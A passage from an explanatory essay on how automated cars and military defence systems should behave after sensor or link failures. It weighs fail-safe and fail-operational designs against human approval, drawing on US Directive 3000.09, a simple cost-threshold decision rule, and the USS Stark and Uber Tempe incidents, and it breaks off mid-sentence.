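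The third arrangement is a separate fallback channel that can only carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre. In *Safe Halt as Fail-safe Concept for Automated Driving Systems* (2023), Ackermann developed one for the German research project UNICARagil. During normal operation, the main system keeps planning an emergency path to a suitable stopping place. If its perception or planning fails, the fallback, which has its own sensors, follows that path, adjusts the car's speed for obstacles and stops. The fallback can't continue the trip, so engineers have much less to verify. Stolte and colleagues note that the component that selects between the normal and emergency routes must itself be fail-operational, because both routes depend on it.

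Ackermann's implementation met its specified requirements in tests, but the thesis recommends validating it in public traffic. A comparable fallback for a tank might lay smoke and reverse along a planned path into cover. This would help only if cover were nearby and the tank could still move.

### Stopping a car that has lost some of its sensors

A minimal risk manoeuvre also needs working sensors, and most earlier research on planning such manoeuvres gave little attention to sensor failure. A study from Keio University in Japan, *Minimum Risk Maneuver Strategy for Automated Driving System* (2026), therefore examined motorway stops after several sensors had failed. Its simulated car had one lidar (a laser scanner that measures distance), eight radars and four cameras.

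The researchers first worked out which information each failure removes. Without the front cameras, the car can't see lane markings, so it should brake in a straight line and not try to follow or change lanes. Without the right-hand camera, it can't judge whether the hard shoulder is usable, so it should not move there. If either the lidar or a radar fails, the other can still detect vehicles, but less accurately, so the car subtracts the sensor's possible error from its measurements. This makes other vehicles appear closer and approaching faster. If both fail, the car has a blind area.

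The car handles a blind area by assuming that something is in it:

- **Ahead:** a stationary obstacle where the sensors last recorded a vehicle, or 200 m away if they had recorded none.
- **Behind:** a vehicle at its last recorded position, or 80 m back, travelling at the speed limit.
- **In the next lane:** a vehicle alongside, moving at the same speed as the car.

The car then chooses among seven manoeuvres, from straight braking to a lane change. It aims to keep at least 5 seconds from a collision with the vehicles ahead and behind, and to stay at least 2 seconds behind the vehicle ahead. The researchers tested the method in three scenarios:

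| Failed sensors | Traffic at the start | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lidar and two front radars | Car at 25 m/s; vehicle 100 m ahead; another 50 m behind at 27 m/s | Stopped in its lane, 1.3 m short of the assumed obstacle |
| Lidar and two rear radars | Car at 22 m/s; vehicle 80 m ahead at 20 m/s; another 50 m behind at 30 m/s | Alternated between braking and holding its speed, then stopped in its lane |
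| Lidar and left-hand radars | Car at 25 m/s in the middle lane; vehicle 50 m ahead at 20 m/s; another 50 m behind in the right lane at 27 m/s | Began lane changes after 7.5 and 12.1 seconds, then stopped on the hard shoulder |

The rear-sensor scenario gives the best evidence for the method, because the researchers also simulated a car that simply braked at 4 m/s². The vehicle behind hit that car after 2.75 seconds. The adaptive car held its speed at first, which gave the driver behind time to react.

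The front-sensor scenario was much closer to failure. The car calculated the braking it needed from its speed and the distance to the assumed obstacle, with a 10% safety margin. At the start, the required braking was 25² / (2 × 100 × 0.9), or about 3.5 m/s². The car interrupted its braking three times because of the vehicle behind, and these interruptions used up most of the margin. The simulation also counted the car as stopped once it had slowed to 2 m/s. From that speed, a real car braking at 4 m/s² would travel another half metre.

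The researchers acknowledge that braking for an imaginary obstacle may cause a real rear-end collision, especially if the following vehicle is closer or its driver reacts more slowly than the assumed 2 seconds. They also set the sensor failures in advance and modelled only complete losses, so the study doesn't test whether the car would detect a fault or cope with a sensor that gives late or distorted data. The three simulated scenarios show that the method can work, but they are too few to estimate how often it would.

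### A vehicle that loses one of four radars

The same geometry applies to an armoured vehicle with four radar faces, one at each corner of the turret. Suppose, for illustration, that each face covers 110 degrees, so that neighbouring faces overlap by 20 degrees. If the front-right face fails, its neighbours still cover 10 degrees at each edge of its quarter. That leaves a gap of 70 degrees and normal detection over the other 290.

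Both launchers may still work, and the defence can use them against threats that the healthy radars track. A drone circling the vehicle may pass from the gap into a covered sector, where the defence can still detect it, though later. A rocket aimed at the vehicle stays on nearly the same bearing, so if it starts in the gap, the radars will probably never detect it.

If an intact defence stops 80% of threats, and threats come equally from all directions, a defence with a 70-degree gap in its coverage stops 80% × 290 / 360, or about 64%. Switching everything off reduces this to zero. But if half the threats come from the direction of the gap, the damaged defence stops only 40%.

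Turning the turret can point the gap at a wall, a friendly vehicle or somewhere else an attack is less likely to come from. If only 5% of threats then come from the gap, the defence stops 76% of all threats, nearly as many as before the damage. But the crew has to turn the turret early, because one that rotates at 30 degrees per second needs 3 seconds to turn through 90 degrees, far longer than a rocket's flight. The main gun turns with the turret, so the best position for the radars may leave the gun pointing the wrong way. If the radars are on the hull, the driver has to turn the whole vehicle.

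Smoke and decoys can make up for some of the lost protection on the blind side, but without the radar something else has to trigger them. An infrared camera might detect a launch and its direction, which could be enough to lay smoke even if the camera can't measure distance well enough to aim an interceptor. Otherwise the crew has to spot the threat and trigger them itself. Smoke can also block the vehicle's own cameras.

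To make these choices, the crew needs to know which sector is blind, whether automatic interception has stopped there, and whether smoke is automatic or manual. A general fault light would not show this. A display could read "Front right blind. No interception there. Smoke manual." It should also show the gap on a plan of the vehicle and move it as the turret turns, because the turret's front right may face the hull's rear. Nearby crews need the same information to cover the gap.

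### The risk of acting half-blind

Critics object that a damaged defence may do more harm than doing nothing. The fault that disabled one radar may also have slightly shifted the one next to it, so that the defence fires in the wrong direction. Cars carry a similar risk. *Automated vehicles* (2026) recommends checking whether a car that has stopped in a motorway lane can still reach the hard shoulder, but warns that the failure could make the car swerve into the left lane.

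Caution is also harder to build into an interceptor than into a brake. The car in the Keio study can assume that a vehicle is closer than measured, because braking somewhat early is usually safe, and it can slow down for an obstacle that may not exist. An interceptor that fires early can miss. For a rocket flying at 250 m/s, a 3 m error in position shifts the time of interception by 12 milliseconds. A tank also shouldn't fire into its blind sector at a rocket it has only assumed is there.

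Defenders of fail-operational design reply that each degraded mode can have its own tested limits. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) describes a proposal by Colwell and colleagues that does this for automated cars. A car's "operational design domain" is the conditions it is designed to drive in, such as certain roads, speeds and weather. When a subsystem degrades, the car may continue only in a smaller "restricted operational domain" that suits its remaining abilities.

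A tank that has lost one radar could still defend itself by intercepting only threats that a healthy radar has tracked throughout their approach. Its defence could withhold any shot into the blind sector and require a longer track near that sector's edges. If these rules left too little time to intercept, the defence would warn the crew instead of firing.

Testing every combination of faults would be impractical. The Keio car has 13 sensors, so even if each one either works or fails completely, there are 2¹³, or 8,192, combinations. The researchers instead grouped failures by the information lost. A tank with four radars and two launchers has 64 combinations, which its designers could group into a few modes, such as one sector without interception, one launcher out of use, or warnings only. For any combination outside the tested modes, the defence should block its launchers and warn the crew,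 as fail-safe design recommends.

The modes also have to account for the whole vehicle. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) notes that designers of automated cars generally don't plan the sensing, computing, power and actuation for such modes together. For example, a tank's three remaining radars are of little use if the damaged radar shared a power supply with both launchers.

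The reply is persuasive in principle, but the detailed evidence for it comes from cars and simulations. A car with tested limits can slow down and stop, but a tank that has lost a sensor or its connection still has to intercept a rocket, with less information and no extra time. An army that wants to rely on a degraded mode should therefore test it in live firings with the relevant radar disconnected.

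## The case for leaving the decision to a person

Designers of fail-safe and fail-operational systems decide in advance what a defence will do after a fault. Supporters of human control would instead have someone on the spot decide whether it may still act. A defence assesses threats using its own sensors and links, so its assessments are least reliable when it has just lost some of them. It may not detect this loss of reliability, because it estimates its confidence from the same data.

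A person may also know things that no sensor on the vehicle measures. The commander of a tank with a damaged radar may know that friendly drones are due overhead, or that the unit has left the area where it expected an ambush. Supporters add that a commander, unlike a computer, can be held accountable for a decision that kills a bystander.

The argument depends on the person having information the machine lacks, or more time than the machine has. A tank commander can look through a periscope, but a radar operator inside a warship may see only the tracks the computer displays. If those tracks are wrong, asking the operator delays the response without adding information.

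### Three arrangements

A person can control an automatic defence in three ways. They can approve each action. They can watch the defence and stop it when necessary, which engineers call supervisory control. Or they can choose the times, places and types of target beforehand and let the defence act by itself within those limits.

Military writers often call these arrangements "human in the loop", "human on the loop" and "human out of the loop". Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* (2026) cautions that these are not universally agreed legal categories, and that how much control a person really has depends on the system's design, its use and whether an operator can intervene in time. "Out of the loop" is also slightly misleading when a person has set the conditions.

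| Arrangement | If the person does nothing | What it requires | If the link to the person fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve each action | No response | Time to judge each threat | The defence stops responding |
| Watch and stop | The defence responds | An accurate display and time to intervene | The defence continues unsupervised |
| Set conditions beforehand | The defence responds within the conditions | Foresight, and sensors that can check the conditions | The defence continues until the conditions no longer hold |

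A defence that needs a person's approval therefore stops acting when the link fails, as a fail-safe design would, while a supervised defence keeps operating unless its designers add a rule to stop it. One vehicle can combine all three arrangements. For example, a tank commander might choose which zones are active, watch the display for false alarms, and approve each use of smoke.

### A study of 28 air defence systems

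*Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) examines air defence systems already in use, whereas much of the debate on autonomous weapons concerns future technology. At least 89 militaries use air defence systems to protect ships, bases and populations from airborne threats. The study provides a qualitative catalogue of the automated and autonomous features of 28 systems from around the world. It also examines how people and machines interacted in four systems that had brought down civilian or friendly aircraft. The cases were Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988, Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 in 2014, Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 in 2020, and friendly aircraft shot down by the American Patriot system.

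Bode and Watts found that as machines took over more tasks, operators moved from active control to passive supervision. This left them with "minimal but impossibly complex roles". An operator may have little to do for hours, then have only seconds to find a mistake in a calculation that the computer has already finished. Bode and Watts call such control meaningless, both because the speed and complexity of the system prevent the operator from deliberating and because each new automated feature has reduced what the operator controls.

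Bode and Watts's larger argument is about norms, or shared understandings of what is appropriate. Militaries added automation step by step, and a smaller role for operators came to seem normal, though policymakers never explicitly adopted it as a standard. States have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations since 2014, and many want a rule requiring "meaningful human control". Bode and Watts argue that existing practice could weaken such a rule before states have agreed on it.

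The incidents are good evidence that supervision can fail. But Bode and Watts chose them because something had gone wrong, so the incidents don't give a failure rate or show whether less automated systems would have done better. A person also decided to fire in all three airliner cases, so requiring approval does not by itself protect bystanders. This fits the study's claim that a person can be formally in charge without really controlling the outcome. The argument about norms is an interpretation and harder to test. The study, published in collaboration with the campaign group Drone Wars UK, supports a new treaty.

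Bode and Watts set three conditions for meaningful control, in addition to the ability to abort. Operators need to understand how the system makes decisions, including its known weaknesses. They need to understand the situation around them, and they must be able to question the system's choices instead of trusting it too much. A sensor fault makes all three conditions harder to meet. A tank commander who has lost one of four radars has to know how the defence behaves with three, while the display has a gap and there are fewer ways to check the remaining tracks.

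### What US policy requires

The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, sets the US military's policy on weapons that select or attack targets with some autonomy. Designers must let the people in charge exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" about using force. The directive covers armed systems, such as a tank's interceptors, but not a car's automatic brakes. It took effect on 25 January 2023 and replaced a version from 2012.

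Leaving the decision to a person does not require a person to approve every shot. Horowitz (2025) argues in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that Pentagon officials and outside experts often cite a human-in-the-loop requirement that US policy doesn't contain. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons classes a weapon as semi-autonomous if it engages only targets that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets by itself. An "operator-supervised" weapon is an autonomous weapon whose operator can intervene and stop an engagement.

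Autonomous weapons generally need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before they enter service. The Directive exempts operator-supervised weapons from this requirement if they defend crewed vehicles, ships or aircraft against "time-critical or saturation attacks". A saturation attack uses so many weapons at once that the defence may be unable to counter them all. The exemption covers only "materiel" targets (equipment, not people). A tank's active protection system would normally seem to qualify, but it would still need ordinary approval, testing and a legal review.

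It is less clear how such a system meets the definition of operator-supervised, which requires that the operator be able to stop an engagement before it causes unacceptable damage, even after the weapon has failed. Nobody can stop the first interceptor when the rocket is 0.8 seconds away. The crew could switch the system off before it fired a second time by mistake, but even one mistaken shot could do unacceptable damage if soldiers were walking beside the vehicle.

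The 2023 version also exempts operator-supervised defences on uncrewed vehicles. Scharre, who led the working group that drafted the 2012 version, explains in *NOTEWORTHY* (2023) that the old rules for exempt defences kept people at the same location as the weapon, where they could shut it down by hand if it malfunctioned. The new rules let them supervise it over a network, so a lost link can also leave the weapon unsupervised.

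### When communications fail

The 2012 version of the US Department of Defense's directive on autonomous weapons required semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms to be designed so that, if communications degraded or failed, they could attack only targets that an authorised operator had already selected. This requirement did not cover supervised defences on crewed vehicles, and the 2023 version omits it.

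The current text of the Directive has more general requirements. If a weapon cannot complete an engagement within the time, area and other limits that its commander and operator intended, it must end the engagement or get further operator input before continuing. The Directive also lists degraded communications and jamming among the causes of failure, and requires designers to minimise the probability and consequences of failures. It adds that minimising failures does not mean "never engaging targets".

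The definitions keep part of the old clause in effect. A semi-autonomous weapon designed to choose its own targets after losing its link would have an autonomous mode, so it would need senior review unless another exemption applied.

Supervised defences on uncrewed vehicles remain a gap in the Directive. If the link fails as a hostile drone approaches, the general rule does not require the defence to hold fire, provided it can still intercept the drone within the permitted time and area. But the exemption depends on an operator being able to intervene, and without the link nobody can. The Directive has no guidance for designers on how to resolve this conflict. A crewed tank avoids the problem because its crew can reach the off switch without a radio link.

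### What operators must be able to see and do

The Directive requires operator interfaces to be easy for trained operators to understand, for example by clearly showing which actions they must perform and which the system will perform. The interface must also provide "transparent feedback on system status" and clear procedures for activating and deactivating functions.

For a tank with a failed radar, the sector-by-sector display described earlier would meet these requirements much better than a single fault light. The reference to "functions" also allows the zone-by-zone standby that soldiers suggested for the Bradley. But the Directive does not specify the type of warning or how quickly it must appear, whereas the rules on emergency braking require a warning light for certain faults.

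Human Rights Watch (2023) criticises the Directive for never defining an "appropriate" level of judgement or saying who determines it. It also notes that the 2023 version deleted several references to "control". A defence official told the group that the department had removed the word for technical accuracy, because it raised questions about how control differs from judgement. The deputy defence secretary can waive the senior review if there is an urgent military need.

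Projects may not follow such policies. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a survey by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The office questioned officials from 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment. The survey concerned a separate memo on responsible AI, but the Directive also calls for monitoring weapons in service.

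The Pentagon appears to have missed the deadline for updating the Directive, which would leave the 2023 text in force. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year after that. President Trump signed it on 5 June, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, so the update was due by 3 September. The memorandum calls for faster adoption of AI but also for "controllable" systems. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action, which is closer to supervising the system than to approving each shot.

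### Threats that arrive before anyone can approve a response

Opponents of case-by-case approval argue that some threats leave no time for it. Reading a prompt and pressing a button takes a person a second or more, and a rocket fired from 200 m may arrive sooner. A vehicle that must wait for approval has no defence against a threat that fast. These opponents say people exercise control earlier, by deciding when and where the defence may be switched on and what it may be used against.

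A ship facing several missiles at once has the same problem. In the earlier example, a sea-skimming missile was visible to the ship's radar for 92 seconds. If eight arrive together, an officer who judges them one at a time has 92 / 8 = 11.5 seconds for each, and the interceptors need part of that time to reach their targets. The Directive lets an operator of a semi-autonomous weapon select a "specific target group", such as a particular flight of enemy aircraft. Approving all eight tracks together would save time, but the officer might miss that one was an airliner.

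The Directive largely follows this reasoning. Its exemption covers defence against urgent attacks on crewed platforms, and it requires limits on time and area. Scharre concludes that the department cannot field autonomous weapons without such limits. Human Rights Watch, which wants a treaty requiring meaningful human control, concedes that the exemption "may be legitimate". It objects mainly to weapons that target people and to reviews that officials can waive.

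NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes an April 2026 revision of US targeting doctrine. The revision envisages AI starting actions while people monitor it, and suggests that the speed of future warfare may require completely autonomous systems, though it acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

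The need for speed is a much better argument for automating last-second defence than for automating targeting in general. A force choosing what to attack can often wait for approval, but a tank crew cannot delay an incoming rocket. Tank crews do sometimes have time against drones. A drone 600 m away flying at 20 m/s takes 30 seconds to arrive, which is long enough for the commander to look at a camera image. Drones are also harder to identify than rockets, so a person's judgement would help most with them. A tank's defence system could therefore intercept rockets automatically but require approval to engage a single drone, though the commander would have less time to judge each drone in a group.

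### Conditions that allow for broken sensors

Setting conditions beforehand has its own weakness, because the defence uses its sensors and links to check whether the conditions are met. For example, a commander may restrict interception to a certain area, but the defence relies on satellite navigation to determine its position. If that position is wrong, it may fire where the commander meant to forbid it. The conditions should therefore include what to do when the information needed to check them fails.

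| Condition | Information needed | Possible effect of a fault | Additional rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only in a permitted area | Satellite position | Stays active outside the area | Go to standby unless the crew confirms the position |
| Only against fast objects heading for the vehicle | Radar track | Fires at a harmless object | Ignore tracks from a radar that has failed its self-test |
| Never against friendly aircraft | IFF reply | Treats a friendly aircraft as unknown | Don't take a missing reply as proof of an enemy |
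| Only until the commander cancels permission | Data link | Never receives the cancellation | Let permission expire unless the commander renews it |

These rules can also leave a vehicle undefended. Suppose an uncrewed vehicle's permission to defend itself lasts five minutes after each renewal. If the link drops for two minutes just after a renewal, the defence keeps working. If it drops for half an hour, the vehicle goes undefended for at least 25 minutes. A longer permission would protect it through more of the outage, but would also let it act for longer on outdated orders.

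On a crewed vehicle, the preset rule only has to cover the time until a person can decide. If a tank's front-right radar fails, the defence could immediately stop firing into that sector and keep the others active. The commander could then decide whether to accept this, switch more of the defence off or move into cover. These decisions take seconds or minutes, and the commander can make them between attacks. An uncrewed vehicle without a link has to keep following its preset rules, as does a robotaxi that has lost contact with its remote assistants.

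Preset rules cannot help with a silent fault, because nothing triggers them. The problem that Bode and Watts describe for operators can also arise for the commanders who set the rules' conditions. Commanders who routinely accept the manufacturer's default settings without knowing how the defence behaves after losing a radar have formally set the conditions but exercised little judgement over them.

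## Is it worse to miss a threat or to act wrongly?

Supporters of fail-safe design worry most about wrong responses, while supporters of fail-operational design worry most about missed threats. Supporters of human control expect the worse error to vary with the situation and want someone on the spot to judge it. Decision theory has a simple rule for weighing the two errors, which helps to show where the three views differ.

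### A threshold for acting

Suppose a defence has detected an object, and p is the probability that the object is a real threat. C_false is the cost of acting when there is no threat, and C_miss is the cost of not acting when there is one. If the defence acts, it is wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_false. If it holds back, the expected cost is p × C_miss. Acting is better when

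(1 − p) × C_false < p × C_miss

which rearranges to

p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

If the two errors cost the same, the defence should act whenever a threat is more likely than not. If a miss costs nine times as much as a wrong action, it should act at any probability above 10%. The costs in this table are invented, and their units are arbitrary:

| Situation | C_false | C_miss | Act above |
|---|---|---|---|
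| Warship in peacetime, firing its gun | 300 | 100 | 75% |
| Warship under attack, firing its gun | 100 | 300 | 25% |
| Warship in peacetime, launching chaff | 1 | 100 | 1% |
| Car on a motorway, nobody close behind | 2 | 100 | 2% |
| Car on a motorway, lorry close behind | 25 | 100 | 20% |
| The same, with a driver who would usually brake anyway | 25 | 10 | 71% |

In peacetime, airliners and friendly aircraft fly near warships, and a mistaken shot could kill hundreds of people or start a war. When a warship is under attack, fewer harmless aircraft remain nearby, and a missile hit leaves the ship less able to stop the next one. Needlessly launching chaff, a cloud of reflective strips that misleads a missile's radar, wastes little more than a cartridge.

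For the car, a crash counts as 100 units of harm. Needless hard braking causes a crash one time in 50 on an open road and one time in four with a lorry close behind, so its average harm is 2 units on the open road and 25 with the lorry. In the last row, the driver would brake in nine emergencies out of ten, so a failure to act automatically causes only 10 units of harm on average.

A switched-off defence never acts, which amounts to a threshold of 100%. The formula gives that threshold only if C_miss is zero, meaning that someone or something else would stop the threat anyway.

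The decision depends on the probability of an attack as well as the threshold, and that probability varies with the circumstances. Suppose that in peacetime one in 1,000 aircraft approaching a warship is attacking, and that a certain radar picture is 100 times as likely in an attack as in a harmless flight. The odds of an attack are 100 to 999, a probability of about 9%, which is too low for the gun but high enough for chaff. If one approach in five is an attack, the same picture gives odds of 25 to 1, or a probability of 96%, and the ship should fire.

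A sensor fault weakens the evidence and often makes the response less likely to succeed. Suppose that, after damage, the radar picture is only five times as likely during an attack as without one, and the gun stops only half the missiles. In peacetime, the probability that the threat is real falls to about 0.5%, too low to justify even launching chaff. In battle, it is still 56%. Firing now prevents only half the harm from a missed threat, so the threshold for firing rises to 100 / (100 + 150), or 40%. The ship should still fire, because 56% is above that threshold. With these numbers, a fail-safe design is right in peacetime and a fail-operational design is right in battle.

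People can disagree about how bad each error is, as well as about the probabilities. Setting C_false and C_miss for a warship means weighing the lives of its crew against the lives of strangers in an airliner, and sensor data cannot determine how to weigh them.

### The attack on the USS Stark

On 17 May 1987, during the Iran–Iraq War, an Iraqi fighter hit the American frigate USS Stark with two Exocet anti-ship missiles, killing 37 sailors. The frigate was patrolling international waters in the Persian Gulf. The United States regarded Iraqi aircraft as friendly, and an article from the U.S. Naval Institute, a professional association, describes the attack as a mistake.

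Rear Admiral Grant Sharp led the formal investigation, and the U.S. Navy (2018) has released a redacted copy of his report. The times below come from his findings, and the radar lock-on and some of the distances come from the Naval Institute. The "duty officer" is the tactical action officer, who was in charge of the ship's combat information centre.

| Local time | Event |
|---|---|
| 20:15 | The captain visits the centre, hears about an Iraqi fighter flying south and tells the duty officer to watch it closely |
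| 20:50 | The operator of the ship's close-in gun leaves for the toilet without telling the duty officer |
| 20:55 | The captain, now on the bridge, asks why the ship's radar does not show the fighter; an operator changes the radar's range setting |
| 20:58 | The radar detects the fighter 130 km away; at about this time the captain goes to his cabin |
| 21:02 | An operator reports that the fighter will pass within 7 km; the fighter's radar locks on to the ship for several seconds |
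| 21:03 | The operator asks to send the standard radio warning; the duty officer replies, "No, wait" |
| 21:05 | The fighter, 60 km away, turns towards the ship, and nobody in the centre notices |
| 21:07 | The fighter launches a missile from 42 km; a lookout sees a bright light but takes it for something on the surface; the duty officer notices the turn and sends for the captain |
| 21:08 | The fighter launches a second missile; the ship sends two radio warnings, and a sailor arms the chaff launchers |
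| 21:09 | The lookout reports an incoming missile, but the report does not reach the duty officer; the first missile hits, and the second follows 20 to 30 seconds later |

The first missile did not explode, but it spread burning fuel through the crew's quarters. The Stark never fired a weapon or launched chaff. Its crew had about 11 minutes from the first radar contact to the first impact, and about two minutes from the missile launch.

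The crew understandably judged the danger to be low at first. According to the Naval Institute, Iraq had flown 330 similar missions in nine months and hit 40 ships, but neither Iraq nor Iran had attacked an American warship. The crew also seems to have misread the fighter's radar signal. A Pentagon chronology in the Los Angeles Times (1987) records that they took it for the kind an aircraft emits while searching.

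The estimate should still have risen when the fighter turned towards the ship. Even a modest probability of attack would have justified a radio warning, a change of course or chaff, because these do little harm if the aircraft is not attacking. Three days earlier, when an Iraqi fighter came within 39 miles of the destroyer USS Coontz, the crew asked it to identify itself, turned the ship to bring its weapons to bear, readied a missile and armed the chaff launcher. That fighter never turned towards the ship. It may never have meant to, so the incident does not prove that the precautions worked, but it shows that a crew could take them without shooting.

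### The gun and the silenced alarm

The Stark's last defence was the Phalanx, a radar-directed gun that destroys missiles within about a mile. An Exocet flying at 600 miles per hour covers that mile in six seconds, so the crew had to authorise the gun to fire well before the missile came into range.

Accounts differ on the gun's setting. Three days after the attack, the captain, Glenn Brindel, told reporters that the crew was switching it from manual to automatic when the first missile hit, according to the Los Angeles Times' *No Time to Fire, U.S. Skipper Says*. The Naval Institute's article describes the gun as turned off in one passage and as going into standby at about 21:08 in another. Sharp found that it was in standby throughout the attack and that nobody had switched it even to manual. Sharp's findings for the U.S. Navy deserve the most weight because they rest on formal hearings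 and technical exhibits, whereas Brindel spoke before the investigation began.

Brindel said he normally avoided automatic mode because the gun might shoot at low-flying aircraft that were not hostile. Anonymous industry sources questioned this in the Los Angeles Times' *Navy Investigators Focusing on Stark’s Failure to Detect Missile*, saying that a crew could program the gun, in any mode, to look only for objects with certain features, such as the speed of a rocket. If they were right, the crew could have reduced the risk to slower aircraft without leaving the gun inactive, though a speed filter would not have prevented every mistake.

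The ship also had a receiver designed to detect the radar signals of incoming missiles, show them on a screen and sound an alarm. The U.S. Naval Institute reports that the main operator had turned off the sound because, he later said, the alarm went off too easily and distracted him from analysing other signals. Neither of the receiver's two operators saw a missile warning on the screen. It is unclear whether the receiver identified the missiles, because its software may have been out of date, so the alarm might not have sounded even if it had been on. The Navy's public findings, which are heavily redacted, do not confirm this account.

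Even in automatic mode, the gun might not have saved the ship. It had intermittently failed one of its operating tests, a fault investigators later traced to a badly connected wire. The crew had not fired it for calibration or training since 22 March. The ship also held its course instead of turning to give its weapons a clear field of fire. Unnamed sources in the Los Angeles Times' *Stark’s Missile System May Have Been Malfunctioning* said there was no evidence that the gun could not have fired. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Navy Panel Stresses Safety After Stark Attack*, Sharp's report concluded that the ship's combat system could have defended it if the crew had used the system properly. Brindel disagreed. In a letter described in the Los Angeles Times' *Stark’s Skipper Blames Faulty Radar*, he admitted "deficiencies in the watch" but mainly blamed the ship's radars and electronics.

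His fear of hitting the wrong aircraft was still reasonable. Little more than a year later, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, as the U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) describes. American Patriot batteries have also shot down friendly aircraft. In December 2024 the USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy jet after identifying it as an anti-ship missile, as The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* recounts.

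### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own automated driving system, and an operator sat behind the wheel to supervise. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

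The car had two forms of emergency braking. Volvo's factory system could warn a driver and brake for pedestrians, but Uber had set it to switch off whenever the computer was driving. Volvo and Uber said this was because their radars used the same frequencies and were likely to misread each other's signals, and because the brakes had no way to prioritize one system's commands over the other's if both sent them.

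Uber's own system could also brake, but Uber had limited it for fear of false alarms. If avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s², or increasing the braking faster than 5 m/s³, the computer delayed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. The operator could also take over during that second, but the computer gave no alert when the delay began. If the car could still avoid the collision within those limits after the delay, it braked. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed gradually, without braking hard to make the impact less severe.

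Early reports did not clearly distinguish Uber's system from Volvo's. The Los Angeles Times (2018), describing the NTSB's preliminary findings, reported that emergency braking was off "to reduce the potential for erratic vehicle behavior". The final report shows that this concern explains Uber's one-second delay, but not the shutdown of Volvo's system.

The car's radar first detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 107 m away, and classified her as a vehicle. Over the next few seconds the computer switched between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle". Each time the label changed, it discarded her previous positions, so it could not determine that she was crossing the road. Uber also had not designed it to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. It planned to steer around her 1.5 seconds before impact. It did not detect an emergency until 1.2 seconds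 before impact, and then the one-second delay began.

The operator had been streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about six seconds before the crash and looked up about a second before it. The alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, and she began to steer 0.02 seconds before impact. The car hit the pedestrian at 63 km/h.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and found that an attentive operator would likely have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It also listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of operators among the contributing causes.

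### What the lost second cost

When the computer recognised the emergency, the car was travelling at 19.3 m/s and had about 22 m to go. At Uber's braking limit of 7 m/s², stopping takes 19.3² / 14, or about 27 m, so the car could not have stopped in time. It could have hit her more slowly, but removing the delay alone would have achieved little, because Uber also limited how quickly braking could build up. At 5 m/s³, the brakes needed 7 / 5 = 1.4 seconds to reach full permitted force, longer than the time left. Braking immediately under that limit would have reduced the impact speed only to about 56 km/h.

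After the crash, Uber allowed braking to build up faster, raising the limit to 20 m/s³, which would have reduced the impact speed to about 38 km/h. These rough estimates ignore any lag in the brakes. They suggest that the earlier, cautious limit mattered more than the one-second delay, and that both had to be changed together.

The computer took 4.4 seconds to recognise the emergency after detecting the pedestrian, far longer than the delay that followed. Uber later simulated the crash with newer software, which classified her correctly 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time. Better recognition would therefore have helped more than braking more readily on a late warning.

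Volvo's system might also have prevented the crash. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement, and its automatic braking prevented a collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to less than 16 km/h in the other three. However, Volvo was testing its own product and assumed that the sensors worked ideally. Thatcham Research, a British organisation, independently recreated the crash on a closed course with a motorised dummy. A standard car of the same model either avoided the dummy or slowed down significantly before hitting it.

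Uber's decision to hold back makes more sense if the operator was always attentive and ready to brake, as in the last row of the table of costs, but she spent about a third of the driving time looking down. If she would have missed one emergency in three, C_miss rises from 10 to 33 and the threshold falls from 71% to 43%. A designer has to measure how often a person is ready to act before relying on that person as the backup.

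The Stark's gun also depended on a person to release it from standby. In both cases there was no warning and no action. A needless warning usually does much less harm than a needless shot or emergency stop, so a defence that is blocked from acting should normally still warn. The threshold for warning can be low, but not zero, because false warnings distract people, which is why the Stark's operator turned off the sound.

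### When a car brakes for nothing

Uber had some reason to fear needless braking. Between September 2016 and March 2018, its test cars had 37 other crashes and incidents while driving themselves. In 25 of them another vehicle hit the test car from behind, which shows that the driver behind often fails to react. The NTSB does not say how many of these followed unnecessary braking, and drivers also run into cars that brake for good reasons.

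After the crash, Uber shortened the one-second delay in stages, testing the effect, and then removed it. It also changed the frequency of its own radars and worked with Volvo to decide which system's commands should take priority, so that Volvo's braking could stay on. Uber reported no increase in hard braking for false emergencies. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because it is self-reported and comes from tests on a one-mile loop at no more than 40 km/h. At motorway speed, the car must respond to objects much further away, and a needless stop is more dangerous.

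The Freightliner investigation into needless braking is still open, and its 18 complaints could reflect very different rates of false stops. Suppose, for illustration, that the trucks had driven 20 million hours. If drivers reported every false stop, there was one about every 1.1 million hours. If they reported only one false stop in 1,000, there was one about every 1,100 hours.

The decision rule also shows how many false stops are tolerable. Over a long period, automatic braking does more good than harm if

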